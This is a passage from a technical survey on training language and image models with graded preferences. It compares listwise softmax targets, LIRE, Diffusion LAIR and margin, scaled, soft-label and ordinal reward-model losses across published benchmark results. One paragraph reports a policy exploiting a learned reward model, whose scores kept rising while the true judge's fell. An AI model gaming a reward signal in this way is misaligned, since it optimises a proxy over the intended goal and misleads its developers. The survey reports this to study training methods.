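The push on response $i$ is $p_i-q_i$, so training raises a response whose share is below its target and lowers one whose share is above it. All the pushes vanish only when $q_i=p_i$ for every response. Taking logs of this equation for two responses and subtracting one from the other cancels the sums and leaves

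$$\hat r_i-\hat r_j=\frac{\psi_i-\psi_j}{T}.$$

At the optimum, the differences in implicit reward therefore equal the score gaps divided by the temperature. The table shows these differences for the spread list (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and the close list (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The pushes are calculated for current implicit rewards of 1, 0 and -1.

| List | $T$ | Target proportions | Target difference between neighbours | Pushes |
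|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1 | 0.503, 0.308, 0.189 | 0.49 | -0.16, +0.06, +0.10 |
| Close | 1 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 | 0.01 | -0.33, +0.09, +0.24 |
| Spread | 0.1 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.0001 | 4.9 | +0.33, -0.24, -0.09 |
| Close | 0.1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.1 | -0.30, +0.09, +0.21 |

At a temperature of 1, the policy has already separated the responses in both lists too far, so training pulls them back together. At 0.1, training pushes the responses in the spread list further apart but still pulls those in the close list together.

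At a temperature of 0.001, the best response in each list has a target probability above 99.99 percent, so neither the gaps nor the order of the other two responses makes a practical difference. At a temperature of 100, both lists have almost uniform targets. The gaps matter only when the temperature is roughly the same size as the gaps.

If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, setting $T=1$ makes the implicit rewards give the same odds of preference as the reward model. Scores between 0 and 1 usually need a lower temperature, because at $T=1$ the best response's target is at most 2.7 times that of the worst.

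Tied scores need no special rule, and the order in which the software lists tied responses doesn't affect the result. With scores of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and $T=0.1$, the two tied responses each have a target of 0.018. The pushes on them are -0.23 and -0.07, which bring their implicit rewards closer together.

### Tests against losses that use only the order

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call this loss InfoNCA. They proved that a policy with unlimited capacity would reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the scores with a penalty whose strength is the product of the two temperatures, $\beta T$ in the notation used here. They also showed that with two responses, the loss becomes ordinary DPO as $T$ approaches zero.

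The model is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the four responses to each prompt from 0 to 10. The last column of the table shows how often people preferred its answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against one random response | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
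| DPO, all pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |

InfoNCA came first on both benchmarks, but people liked the best-against-the-rest version of DPO slightly more. The default temperature of 0.01 also limits how much the gaps can help. At that temperature, a half-point lead on the 10-point scale gives the best response $e^{50}$ times the target of the next one. Even if the ratings were first divided by 10, the factor would be 148. InfoNCA at this setting is therefore close to a rank-only loss that picks the best response from the list.

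The results with shorter lists fit this reading. With only two responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as DPO. It outperformed DPO only with more responses per prompt.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test at NVIDIA. They used one large reward model both to score the training responses and to judge the trained policies, so the scores had no errors by the standard of the test. The policies started from versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each pair for DPO consisted of the highest-scoring response and a random one. The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out chat prompts.

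| Loss | 8B, two responses | 8B, four responses | 70B, two responses | 70B, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | | 81.7 | |
| Softmax target | 69.1 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| Squared error on centred scores | 63.3 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 76.1 |

With two responses, the softmax target differs from DPO only in using the gap, and it brought no consistent improvement. On AlpacaEval prompts, it was 1.2 points ahead of DPO with the smaller model and 1.3 points behind with the larger one. The choice of pairs may partly explain this, because the best response often scores well above a random one, which makes the two losses' targets similar. But the result shows that accurate gaps don't guarantee a better policy.

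The squared-error loss was consistently worse. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a few very large gaps can dominate training, whereas the softmax loss's gradient on each score never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

### LIRE

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, use the scores differently. Their loss is the negative of the average score, weighted by the policy's own probabilities over the list:

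$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_iR_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)^{1/T_\pi}}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)^{1/T_\pi}}.$$

$R_i$ is the score after a softmax over the list, and $T_\pi$ is a temperature for the policy's probabilities. The loss needs no reference policy. It pushes a response's log-probability by $P_i(R_i-\bar R)/T_\pi$, where $\bar R$ is the weighted average score.

This loss has no finite target because it is lowest when the best response takes all the probability in the list, even if its lead is only 0.01. The gaps work more like multipliers. With $P$ equal to (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the push on the best response is about 50 times as strong for the spread list as for the close one.

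The push also depends on $P_i$, so training barely changes the probability of a good response that is very improbable under the policy. If the log-probabilities of two responses differ by 50, the less probable one has almost no weight at $T_\pi=1$ but 0.7 percent of the weight at $T_\pi=10$. This may be why LIRE worked best at moderate temperatures. On lists of four responses, its win rate was 79.9 percent at a temperature of 1, 86.3 percent at 5 and 76.0 percent at 20.

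Zhu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on Anthropic HH and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used two reward models to compare the outputs with human-written ones, then averaged the two win rates. With ordinary pairs, LIRE's average win rate was 76.5 percent on dialogue and 70.2 percent on summaries, compared with 72.8 and 59.8 percent for DPO. In a smaller test, people preferred LIRE's dialogue answers to DPO's 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

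They also compared the methods on longer lists:

| Method | Dialogue, six responses | Summaries, three responses |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| RRHF | 69.7 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 72.1 | 67.5 |
| LIRE | 78.0 | 73.1 |

RRHF uses only the ranking and penalizes pairs in the wrong order. LIRE's lead of about 6 points over DPO is large, but LIRE also drops the reference policy and uses a different loss function, so the score gaps may not explain the lead. One of the two judges also supplied the training scores, a problem that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. On the six-response lists, LIRE and DPO had the same average score from that judge (-0.77) and nearly the same from the other (0.00 and -0.02).

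### Mixing several criteria

A response can be the most honest in its list and the least helpful. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, give each criterion its own target distribution $p^{(k)}$ and average them with weights $a_k$ that add up to one:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_k a_k\,p_i^{(k)}\Big)\log q_i.$$

Averaging distributions limits the influence of a single extreme score more than averaging scores does. Suppose one criterion favors response A by 2 and another favors response B by 6, with equal weights and a temperature of 1. Averaging the scores gives B a lead of 2. Averaging the distributions gives A 44 percent and B 56 percent, which corresponds to a score lead of only 0.23 for B. This helps if the extreme score is a mistake, but it discards information if the score reflects a serious fault.

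They trained on UltraFeedback's ratings for four criteria and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With equal weights, the method scored 46.2 percent on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 43.7 for DPO, 63.3 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 58.4, and 61.5 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 60.5. Both baselines, DPO and SimPO, use single pairs, so these gains combine the effects of longer lists and a different target. The paper doesn't specify how they converted the ratings into distributions, so the role of the gaps is unclear.

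On the 1B model, targets based on a single criterion already reached 45.5 to 45.8 percent, so mixing accounts for only about 0.5 points of the improvement. A scheduler that varied the weights reached 46.8 percent, but it was fitted to average accuracies on the same six benchmarks.

They also present the weights as a way to change the model's priorities after training. The formulas don't support this, since the policy never receives the weights as an input. The loss is linear in the target, so drawing random weights during training gives the same expected loss as using their average.

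### Centred weights in Diffusion LAIR

The clearest evidence that gaps can help a listwise target comes from image generation. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diffusion LAIR for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so Diffusion LAIR replaces the implicit reward with $s_i$, which measures how much better the trained model removes noise from image $i$ than the reference model does.

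They subtract the average from the softmax target to get a centred advantage weight, then add a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$w_i=p_i-\frac1K,\qquad -\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_is_i+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i^2.$$

Images with above-average proportions get positive weights, the others get negative ones, and the weights add up to zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the target:

$$s_i^*=\frac{K}{2\lambda}w_i.$$

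Completing the square shows that this is a squared-error loss around $s_i^*$, but its targets are spaced differently from those of cross-entropy. For the spread list at $T=0.1$, the weights are 0.659, -0.326 and -0.333, so the middle and worst images have almost the same target. Cross-entropy would keep both neighbouring pairs 4.9 apart. At a low temperature, LAIR therefore mainly separates the best image from the others and mostly discards the gaps among the rest.

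The training data came from Pick-a-Pic, which has about a million image pairs but only 59,000 distinct prompts. The researchers grouped the images for each prompt into lists of up to 30 and scored them with a reward model called PickScore. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on a standard set of 1,632 prompts. The model's average PickScore rose from 21.24 to 21.99, compared with 21.50 for the diffusion version of DPO. Its score on ImageReward, a separate reward model, rose from 0.17 to 0.81, compared with 0.35 for DPO.

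They then removed information from the scores while keeping the same lists:

| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| RankDPO, a separate rank-only loss | 21.64 | 0.398 |
| LAIR with evenly spaced ranks | 21.73 | 0.579 |
| LAIR with only the winner marked | 21.94 | 0.780 |
| LAIR with full scores, $T=0.05$ | 21.99 | 0.811 |
| LAIR with full scores, $T=1$ | 21.98 | 0.801 |

Full scores appear to work far better as a target than evenly spaced ranks, but using only the winner works nearly as well as using full scores, even though it provides less information than a ranking. The spacing may have hurt the evenly spaced version. If its temperature was also 0.05, the best image in a list of 30 would get only half of the target probability, and most of the rest would go to the next few images.

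The winner-only version is the stronger rank-only baseline. Compared with it, using the gaps accounts for about 8 percent of the total improvement in PickScore and 5 percent of the total improvement in ImageReward. The advantage is small, but it appears on all five measures Wang and colleagues used and at both higher temperatures.

The penalty mattered more than the choice between those temperatures. Dividing $\lambda$ by five lowered the average PickScore to 21.3, and multiplying it by five lowered the score to 21.7.

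### Errors in the scores and when to use a target

A finite target stops a policy from separating close responses indefinitely, but it also carries over errors in the scores. If one score is 0.1 too high, that response's target margin over every other response in the list is too high by $0.1/T$, or by 1 at a temperature of 0.1, and longer training brings the policy closer to this wrong target. In a weighted pairwise loss, the same error changes the weights of some pairs, but it changes the direction of training only for pairs whose order it reverses.

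Diffusion LAIR was fairly robust to random errors in the training scores. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score lowered the average PickScore from 21.99 to 21.87, and doubling the noise lowered it to 21.76. Even the smaller drop was larger than the improvement that using the score gaps had given over the winner-only version. However, a reward model's consistent biases do not cancel across prompts the way random errors partly do.

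A flawed scorer greatly reduced win rates in NVIDIA's experiments. When the policy generated new responses throughout training and the true judge scored them, the softmax target won 78.6 percent of comparisons with the 8B model and 85.7 percent with the 70B model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the judge with a reward model trained on its preferences. The win rates fell to 57.3 and 52.9 percent, far below those of DPO trained directly on the judge's preferences. The learned scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. The squared-error loss failed in the same way, so the cause was the scorer rather than the softmax.

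The temperature also affects which answer a softmax target favors when people's preferences conflict. In the earlier example, where most people preferred the short answer but the average preference was for the long one, a softmax target with $T=1$ favors the long answer by 0.17, while one with $T=0.1$ favors the short answer by 0.41. A squared error on the gaps favors the long answer by 0.6, which equals the average preference. Squared error is therefore attractive if the gaps measure how much people care, despite its weaker results with reward-model scores.

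Using the scores as a target suits data in which one reliable scorer has rated every response on the same scale, especially if many responses are close in quality and training will run long enough for a pairwise loss to push the model's scores for them apart. Weighting pairs is safer when the gap sizes are only approximate. It also works with strength labels that no set of scores can reproduce. For example, an annotator might call A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A only slightly better than C. If "slightly better" means a gap of 1, the first two labels imply a gap of 2 between A and C, but the third gives 1. A pairwise loss can use each label as a weight without resolving the contradiction.

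## Using graded human judgements in reward models

Developers can also use strength labels a step earlier, when they train the reward model. This is the cleanest setting for testing whether gaps help, because researchers can train reward models with different losses on the same pairs and labels, then easily measure how often each model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. People also state the gaps themselves, so researchers don't have to infer them from a model that has seen only binary choices.

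### Margin, scaled and soft-label losses

Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one. The regular Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. A strength label can change it in three ways:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

$$\text{scaled: } -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$\text{soft label: } -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

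Both $m$ and $p$ increase with the strength of the preference. The margin and scaled losses treat the gap in the same way as ODPO's margin and a simple multiplier. The soft-label loss replaces the certainty that one response is better with a probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give these typical values:

| Label | Margin | Weight in the scaled loss | Soft-label probability | $\Delta$ at which the soft-label loss is lowest |
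|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so it reduces the gap $\Delta$ between two scores when $\sigma(\Delta)$ exceeds $p$. The margin and scaled losses never reduce the gap. The target $p$ is the softmax target for a list of two responses, except that it comes from a person's label instead of a score.

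Afsharrad and colleagues trace the soft-label loss to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. Apple's follow-up, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), reports that human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of the preference data, mostly when prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Because of this disagreement, certainty can be the wrong target for a reward model.

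Researchers use these names loosely, so the position of $m$ in the formula is a better guide to the type of loss than the name. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", but its formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, which makes it a scaled loss.

### The margin term in Llama 2 and Llama 3

The margin version comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models. Annotators chose between two responses and graded how strongly they preferred their choice, using the four levels in the table above. The lowest level included "unsure". Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model, a small one (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

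| Label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Adding the margin raised overall accuracy by about half a point. Most of the gain came on the clearest pairs, which Meta's researchers considered most important for improving the chat model. Tripling the margins raised accuracy only slightly on those pairs and lowered it on the closest ones.

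The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. Meta's researchers warned that this could affect reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

Meta dropped the margin term from the reward model loss for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats this explanation and adds that using the size of a preference has not become standard practice.

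Llama 3's developers still used the strength labels to filter close pairs out of the reward model's training data. This left only the top two grades, whose margins would differ by just 1 even with Llama 2's large margins. Meta's decision to drop the margin is therefore evidence that a margin adds little to a large dataset without close pairs, but it is weaker evidence about data that still contains all four grades.

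Some researchers have calculated the strength of each preference instead of asking people for it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), adding a margin improved the reward model when applied to all the data. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly because those responses were already far apart. It worked well when combined with soft labels, which kept the training loss from falling too quickly on these easy pairs.

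To set any of these margins, someone must decide how many units of reward "slightly better" is worth. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids this by using judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, and the reward model currently scores C 0.8 above D. The loss then uses 0.8 as the margin for A over B. Training treats this margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its scores for C and D.

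### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss alongside HelpSteer2-Preference, the NVIDIA dataset whose labels average the three most similar annotations for each pair. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with the regular, margin and scaled losses, using 1, 2 and 3 as the margins and weights. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

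| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, started from a regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The last column gives scores for models that started from a regression model, trained with squared error to predict each response's helpfulness rating, and were then trained with one of the Bradley-Terry losses. The regression model alone scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

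The scaled loss led by 1.2 points when training started from scratch and by 0.7 points when it started from the regression model. The regular loss did best on reasoning, so the strength labels didn't help everywhere. Ratings and strength labels were about equally useful, since the regression model scored 93.0 and the scaled loss scored 92.7 from scratch.

These leads are small compared with the uncertainty. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score. This gives every loss the same advantage, but it makes differences of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret. They also retrained the 93.7 model after removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the dataset's prompts, and the score fell to 93.3. Whether the overlap or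 chance caused this drop, it was larger than the margin loss's 0.3-point lead over the regular loss.

Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as choosing the loss. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar.

The choice of loss made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues trained policies directly with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, each with a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the starting model's 55.7. Scaled DPO had the highest score on MT-Bench, 8.74 out of 10, compared with 8.66 for regular DPO and 8.58 for margin DPO.

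### Why scaling might beat a margin

Wang and colleagues describe scaling the loss as equivalent to repeating the pairs with stronger preferences, so that a "much better" pair counts three times. Unlike the margin loss, scaling doesn't assume that the pair's rewards should differ by at least 3. In their example, the model already orders a "much better" pair correctly, with $\Delta=1$, and the margin loss is 2.13 while the scaled loss is 0.94. They argue that such a high margin loss could lead the model away from a correct prediction.

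The loss value is a poor guide to how strongly each loss trains the model, because training follows the gradient. In the paper's example, the margin loss pushes the two rewards apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.88 and the scaled loss with one of 0.81, and both strengthen the correct prediction.

As in policy training, scaling the loss by the preference gap produces larger gradients on wrongly ordered pairs than adding a margin does, while a margin produces larger gradients on pairs that are already well separated. RewardBench measures only whether the reward model orders each pair correctly, which favors scaling.

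Wang and colleagues also expect scaling to be more robust to labelling errors, since annotators make more of them when the preference is slight. The gradients support this. At $\Delta=0$, the gradient magnitude for a "slightly better" pair is 0.50 under both the scaled and regular losses, but 0.73 with a margin of 1. The margin loss therefore gives the least reliable labels more influence than the regular loss does. Starting the margins at zero would avoid this.

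The short training run may also have helped scaling, because weights have the most effect when training is short. The researchers used a single pass through the data because further passes caused overfitting.

In NVIDIA's later work on HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues cited the earlier comparison and used the scaled loss for all their Bradley-Terry reward models without testing it again. One of these models scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, while the same starting model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3 percent. Both used the scaled loss, so the improvement reflects the data.

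The same paper argues that RewardBench is no longer a good test. Some correct and incorrect math answers have different formatting, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking the math. GPT-4 decided the right answer for some of the harder chat comparisons, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. The best models also score above 95 percent, leaving little room for improvement.

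### Ordinal regression

Developers have to choose margins, weights and soft-label probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the meaning of each label from the data. Here $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, so it can be negative when the second is better.

The method works as follows:

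1. The reward model scores both responses, which gives $\Delta$.
2. The annotator perceives this difference with random noise that follows a logistic distribution.
3. A series of thresholds divides the number line into intervals, one for each label.
4. The annotator gives the label whose interval contains the perceived difference.

The chance that the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\zeta$ is $\sigma(\zeta-\Delta)$. The probability of a label whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$ is therefore

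$$P(\text{label})=\sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the label the annotator gave. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together.

Suppose the thresholds are $\pm0.5$, $\pm1.5$ and $\pm3$, and $\Delta=2$. The label "better" then has probability $\sigma(3-2)-\sigma(1.5-2)=0.731-0.378=0.354$, and its loss is 1.04. The table gives the probability of every label and how strongly each would push $\Delta$ up or down.

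| Label for the first response | Interval | Probability | Push on $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 3 | 0.269 | +0.73 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.354 | +0.11 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.195 | -0.44 |
| Tie | -0.5 to 0.5 | 0.107 | -0.74 |
| Slightly worse | -1.5 to -0.5 | 0.047 | -0.89 |
| Worse | -3 to -1.5 | 0.023 | -0.96 |
| Much worse | below -3 | 0.007 | -0.99 |

Here, a "slightly better" label pulls the rewards closer together, because a difference of 2 is too large for that label. Under the margin or scaled loss, the same label would push them further apart.

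Several earlier losses are special cases of the ordinal regression loss. With a single threshold at zero, it is the Bradley-Terry loss. With one threshold on each side of zero, it is Rao and Kupper's model of ties. For the "much better" label, the probability is $\sigma(\Delta-3)$, which gives exactly the margin loss with a margin of 3. The two losses differ on the weaker labels, because a margin treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", while ordinal regression also sets an upper limit on $\Delta$.

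Learning the thresholds creates a problem of scale. If everything in the example is multiplied by 10, so that $\Delta$ is 20 and the interval for "better" runs from 15 to 30, the probability of "better" rises from 0.354 to 0.993, although the model has learned nothing new about the responses. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best.

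Without a penalty on their size, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares made them settle. The rewards settled too, because a reward difference has to stay near the interval for its label.

The symmetric version uses the same thresholds on both sides of zero. An asymmetric version learns them separately, and a third variant sums a logistic loss over the thresholds instead of using the probability of the label. The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 comparisons, which makes sense if the order in which annotators see the responses is arbitrary. The method could also train a policy directly, with implicit rewards in place of $\Delta$, but Afsharrad and colleagues did not test this.

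### Results by model and dataset

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two HelpSteer datasets. Each cell below shows the RewardBench average, then the RM-Bench total. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors and is unaffected by differences in length and formatting.

| Dataset and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
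| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 |
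| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 |

The symmetric version beat all three older losses in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On RewardBench, it lost to the scaled loss with Mistral on both datasets, and to both the soft-label and scaled losses with Zephyr on HelpSteer2. On RM-Bench, it lost to the margin loss twice. Averaged over the six rows, it led the best older loss by less than 2 points on RewardBench and by about 1 point on RM-Bench.

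Each result comes from a single random seed, and another of their experiments suggests how much scores can vary. Using Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, they moved the strength labels of some training pairs up or down one level at random. The RewardBench average was 84.3 with the original labels, and 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of them changed. These scores show no steady trend, so much of the spread of almost 4 points is probably chance, and many of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

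The experiment also suggests that fine distinctions between grades matter little for putting responses in the right order. Blurring every grade by moving its label one level left RewardBench accuracy unchanged. Such a move can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but it never reverses a preference. Some rough information about the size of the gap also survives, since a "much better" pair never drops below "better".

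Ordinal regression may have an advantage because it can use ties. Its 8,677 training pairs from HelpSteer2 include ties, which make up about 22 percent of that dataset. The ordinal loss trains the model to give tied responses similar rewards. A scaled loss with a weight equal to the label would ignore ties, because their weight would be zero.

Predicting the strength of a preference is a different test from predicting its direction. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact label 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older losses, and the best results were 16.1 percent exact and 48.7 percent within one level.

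Those baselines are very weak. Always guessing a tie would be exactly right for about 22 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs and within one level for about 55 percent. The researchers also fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models. Five passes through that data had probably made the reward differences larger than they would be on new pairs, so fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test. The ordinal model does beat always guessing a tie, so it has learned something about preference strength.

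### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

The main tables in *Beyond Binary Preferences* show which use of the strength labels worked best, but they have no regular Bradley-Terry baseline, so they can't show whether any of these uses beat ignoring the labels. The only comparison with the regular loss uses Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the model trained with the regular loss made 433 errors, and the one trained with the symmetric ordinal loss made 282, or 35 percent fewer.

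In misranked pairs, the average amount by which the wrong response's reward exceeded the right one's fell from 3.827 to 0.501. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model's remaining mistakes are low-confidence and occur on ambiguous pairs.

A change of scale could explain most of the reduction in error size. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, whereas nothing in the regular loss stops rewards from growing over repeated passes through the data. The largest error fell from about 20 to about 2.5, a factor of 8, and the average error fell by a factor of 7.6. Dividing every reward by about 8 would shrink both figures by about as much, without changing the order of any pair. The number of errors would stay at 433, so the fall to 282 is a separate and more meaningful improvement.

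Smaller rewards are still better calibrated when read as Bradley-Terry probabilities. An error of 3.827 means 98 percent confidence in the wrong response, and an error of 0.501 means 62 percent. But a developer could get the same benefit by dividing the regular model's rewards by a constant chosen on held-out data. In reinforcement learning, dividing all rewards by 8 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for leaving the reference policy by 8, so tuning that penalty would compensate for the difference in scale. A fairer measure would divide each model's errors by its typical reward difference on pairs it orders correctly.

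### Margin against scaling

The two studies disagree most where their setups are most similar. Both trained a Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer2's strength labels and tested it on RewardBench. The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the margin loss with the 70-billion-parameter model, but 4.5 points lower with the 8-billion-parameter model. With Mistral on the same data, the scaled loss scored 5.1 points higher.

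Longer training might explain only part of the Llama result. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for up to eight passes, and weights matter less as training continues, but they trained Mistral for the same number of passes.

Which loss scores higher also depends on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in both of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and in five of Afsharrad and colleagues' six. On RM-Bench, the margin loss won four of six comparisons. With Mistral trained on HelpSteer3, the scaled loss led by 2.9 points on RewardBench and trailed by 3.6 on RM-Bench.

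Across the two studies, neither loss is reliably better, because their ranking changes with the base model. A developer who already has strength labels would do best to train the intended base model with each of these losses and with the regular one, using several seeds, before choosing.

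## Do gaps reduce the amount of data needed?

A loss that adds little accuracy on a fixed dataset could still be worth using if it reached the same accuracy with fewer comparisons. The argument that gaps make this possible has four steps:

1. Gaps carry information that the order of the responses leaves out.
2. This information concerns differences in reward, which are what the model has to learn.
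3. Developers can measure gaps accurately enough to use them.
4. Measuring the gaps costs less than collecting the comparisons they replace.

In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, people strongly prefer response A to C but only slightly prefer A to B. B must then be better than C, even though nobody compared them. If A is 3 points better than C and 1 point better than B, B is 2 points better than C. Without the sizes of the gaps, the two comparisons show only that A is the best of the three, and ranking B and C would take another comparison.

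A choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit of information. A label with six levels, such as a scale from -3 to 3 without zero, carries at most $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. Annotators' errors lower both figures. If all six levels are equally common, and annotators give the right label half the time and a neighbouring one otherwise, the label carries 1.22 bits about the true level and its direction alone carries 0.73. Grading the preference then adds only about half a bit per pair.

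### Learning gaps from repeated choices

The main objection is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer who can collect enough repeated choices can estimate the gaps from how often each response wins, without asking anyone how much better one response is than another.

Larger gaps take more repeated comparisons to estimate. *Preference Learning with Response Time* proves that if the reward is a linear function of a response's features, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if the estimate also uses response times. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how many times people must compare a single pair to estimate its gap with a standard error of 0.25.

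| Gap | Choices that favor the better response | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, with response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 81 | 69 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 354 | 106 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2,407 | 162 |

With a gap of 5, only about one choice in 150 goes to the worse response, so estimating that rate takes thousands of comparisons. The last column assumes that the drift-diffusion model is exactly right and that reading takes no time. The paper's experiments, including one on pairs of images, use simulated response times, so they don't test these assumptions.

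Since most large datasets have only one choice per pair, a reward model has to infer the gaps from choices between other responses. Kaufmann and colleagues measure how well it does this with the Pearson distance correlation:

$$\text{Corr}\big(|r(y)-r(y')|,\;|r_\theta(y)-r_\theta(y')|\big).$$

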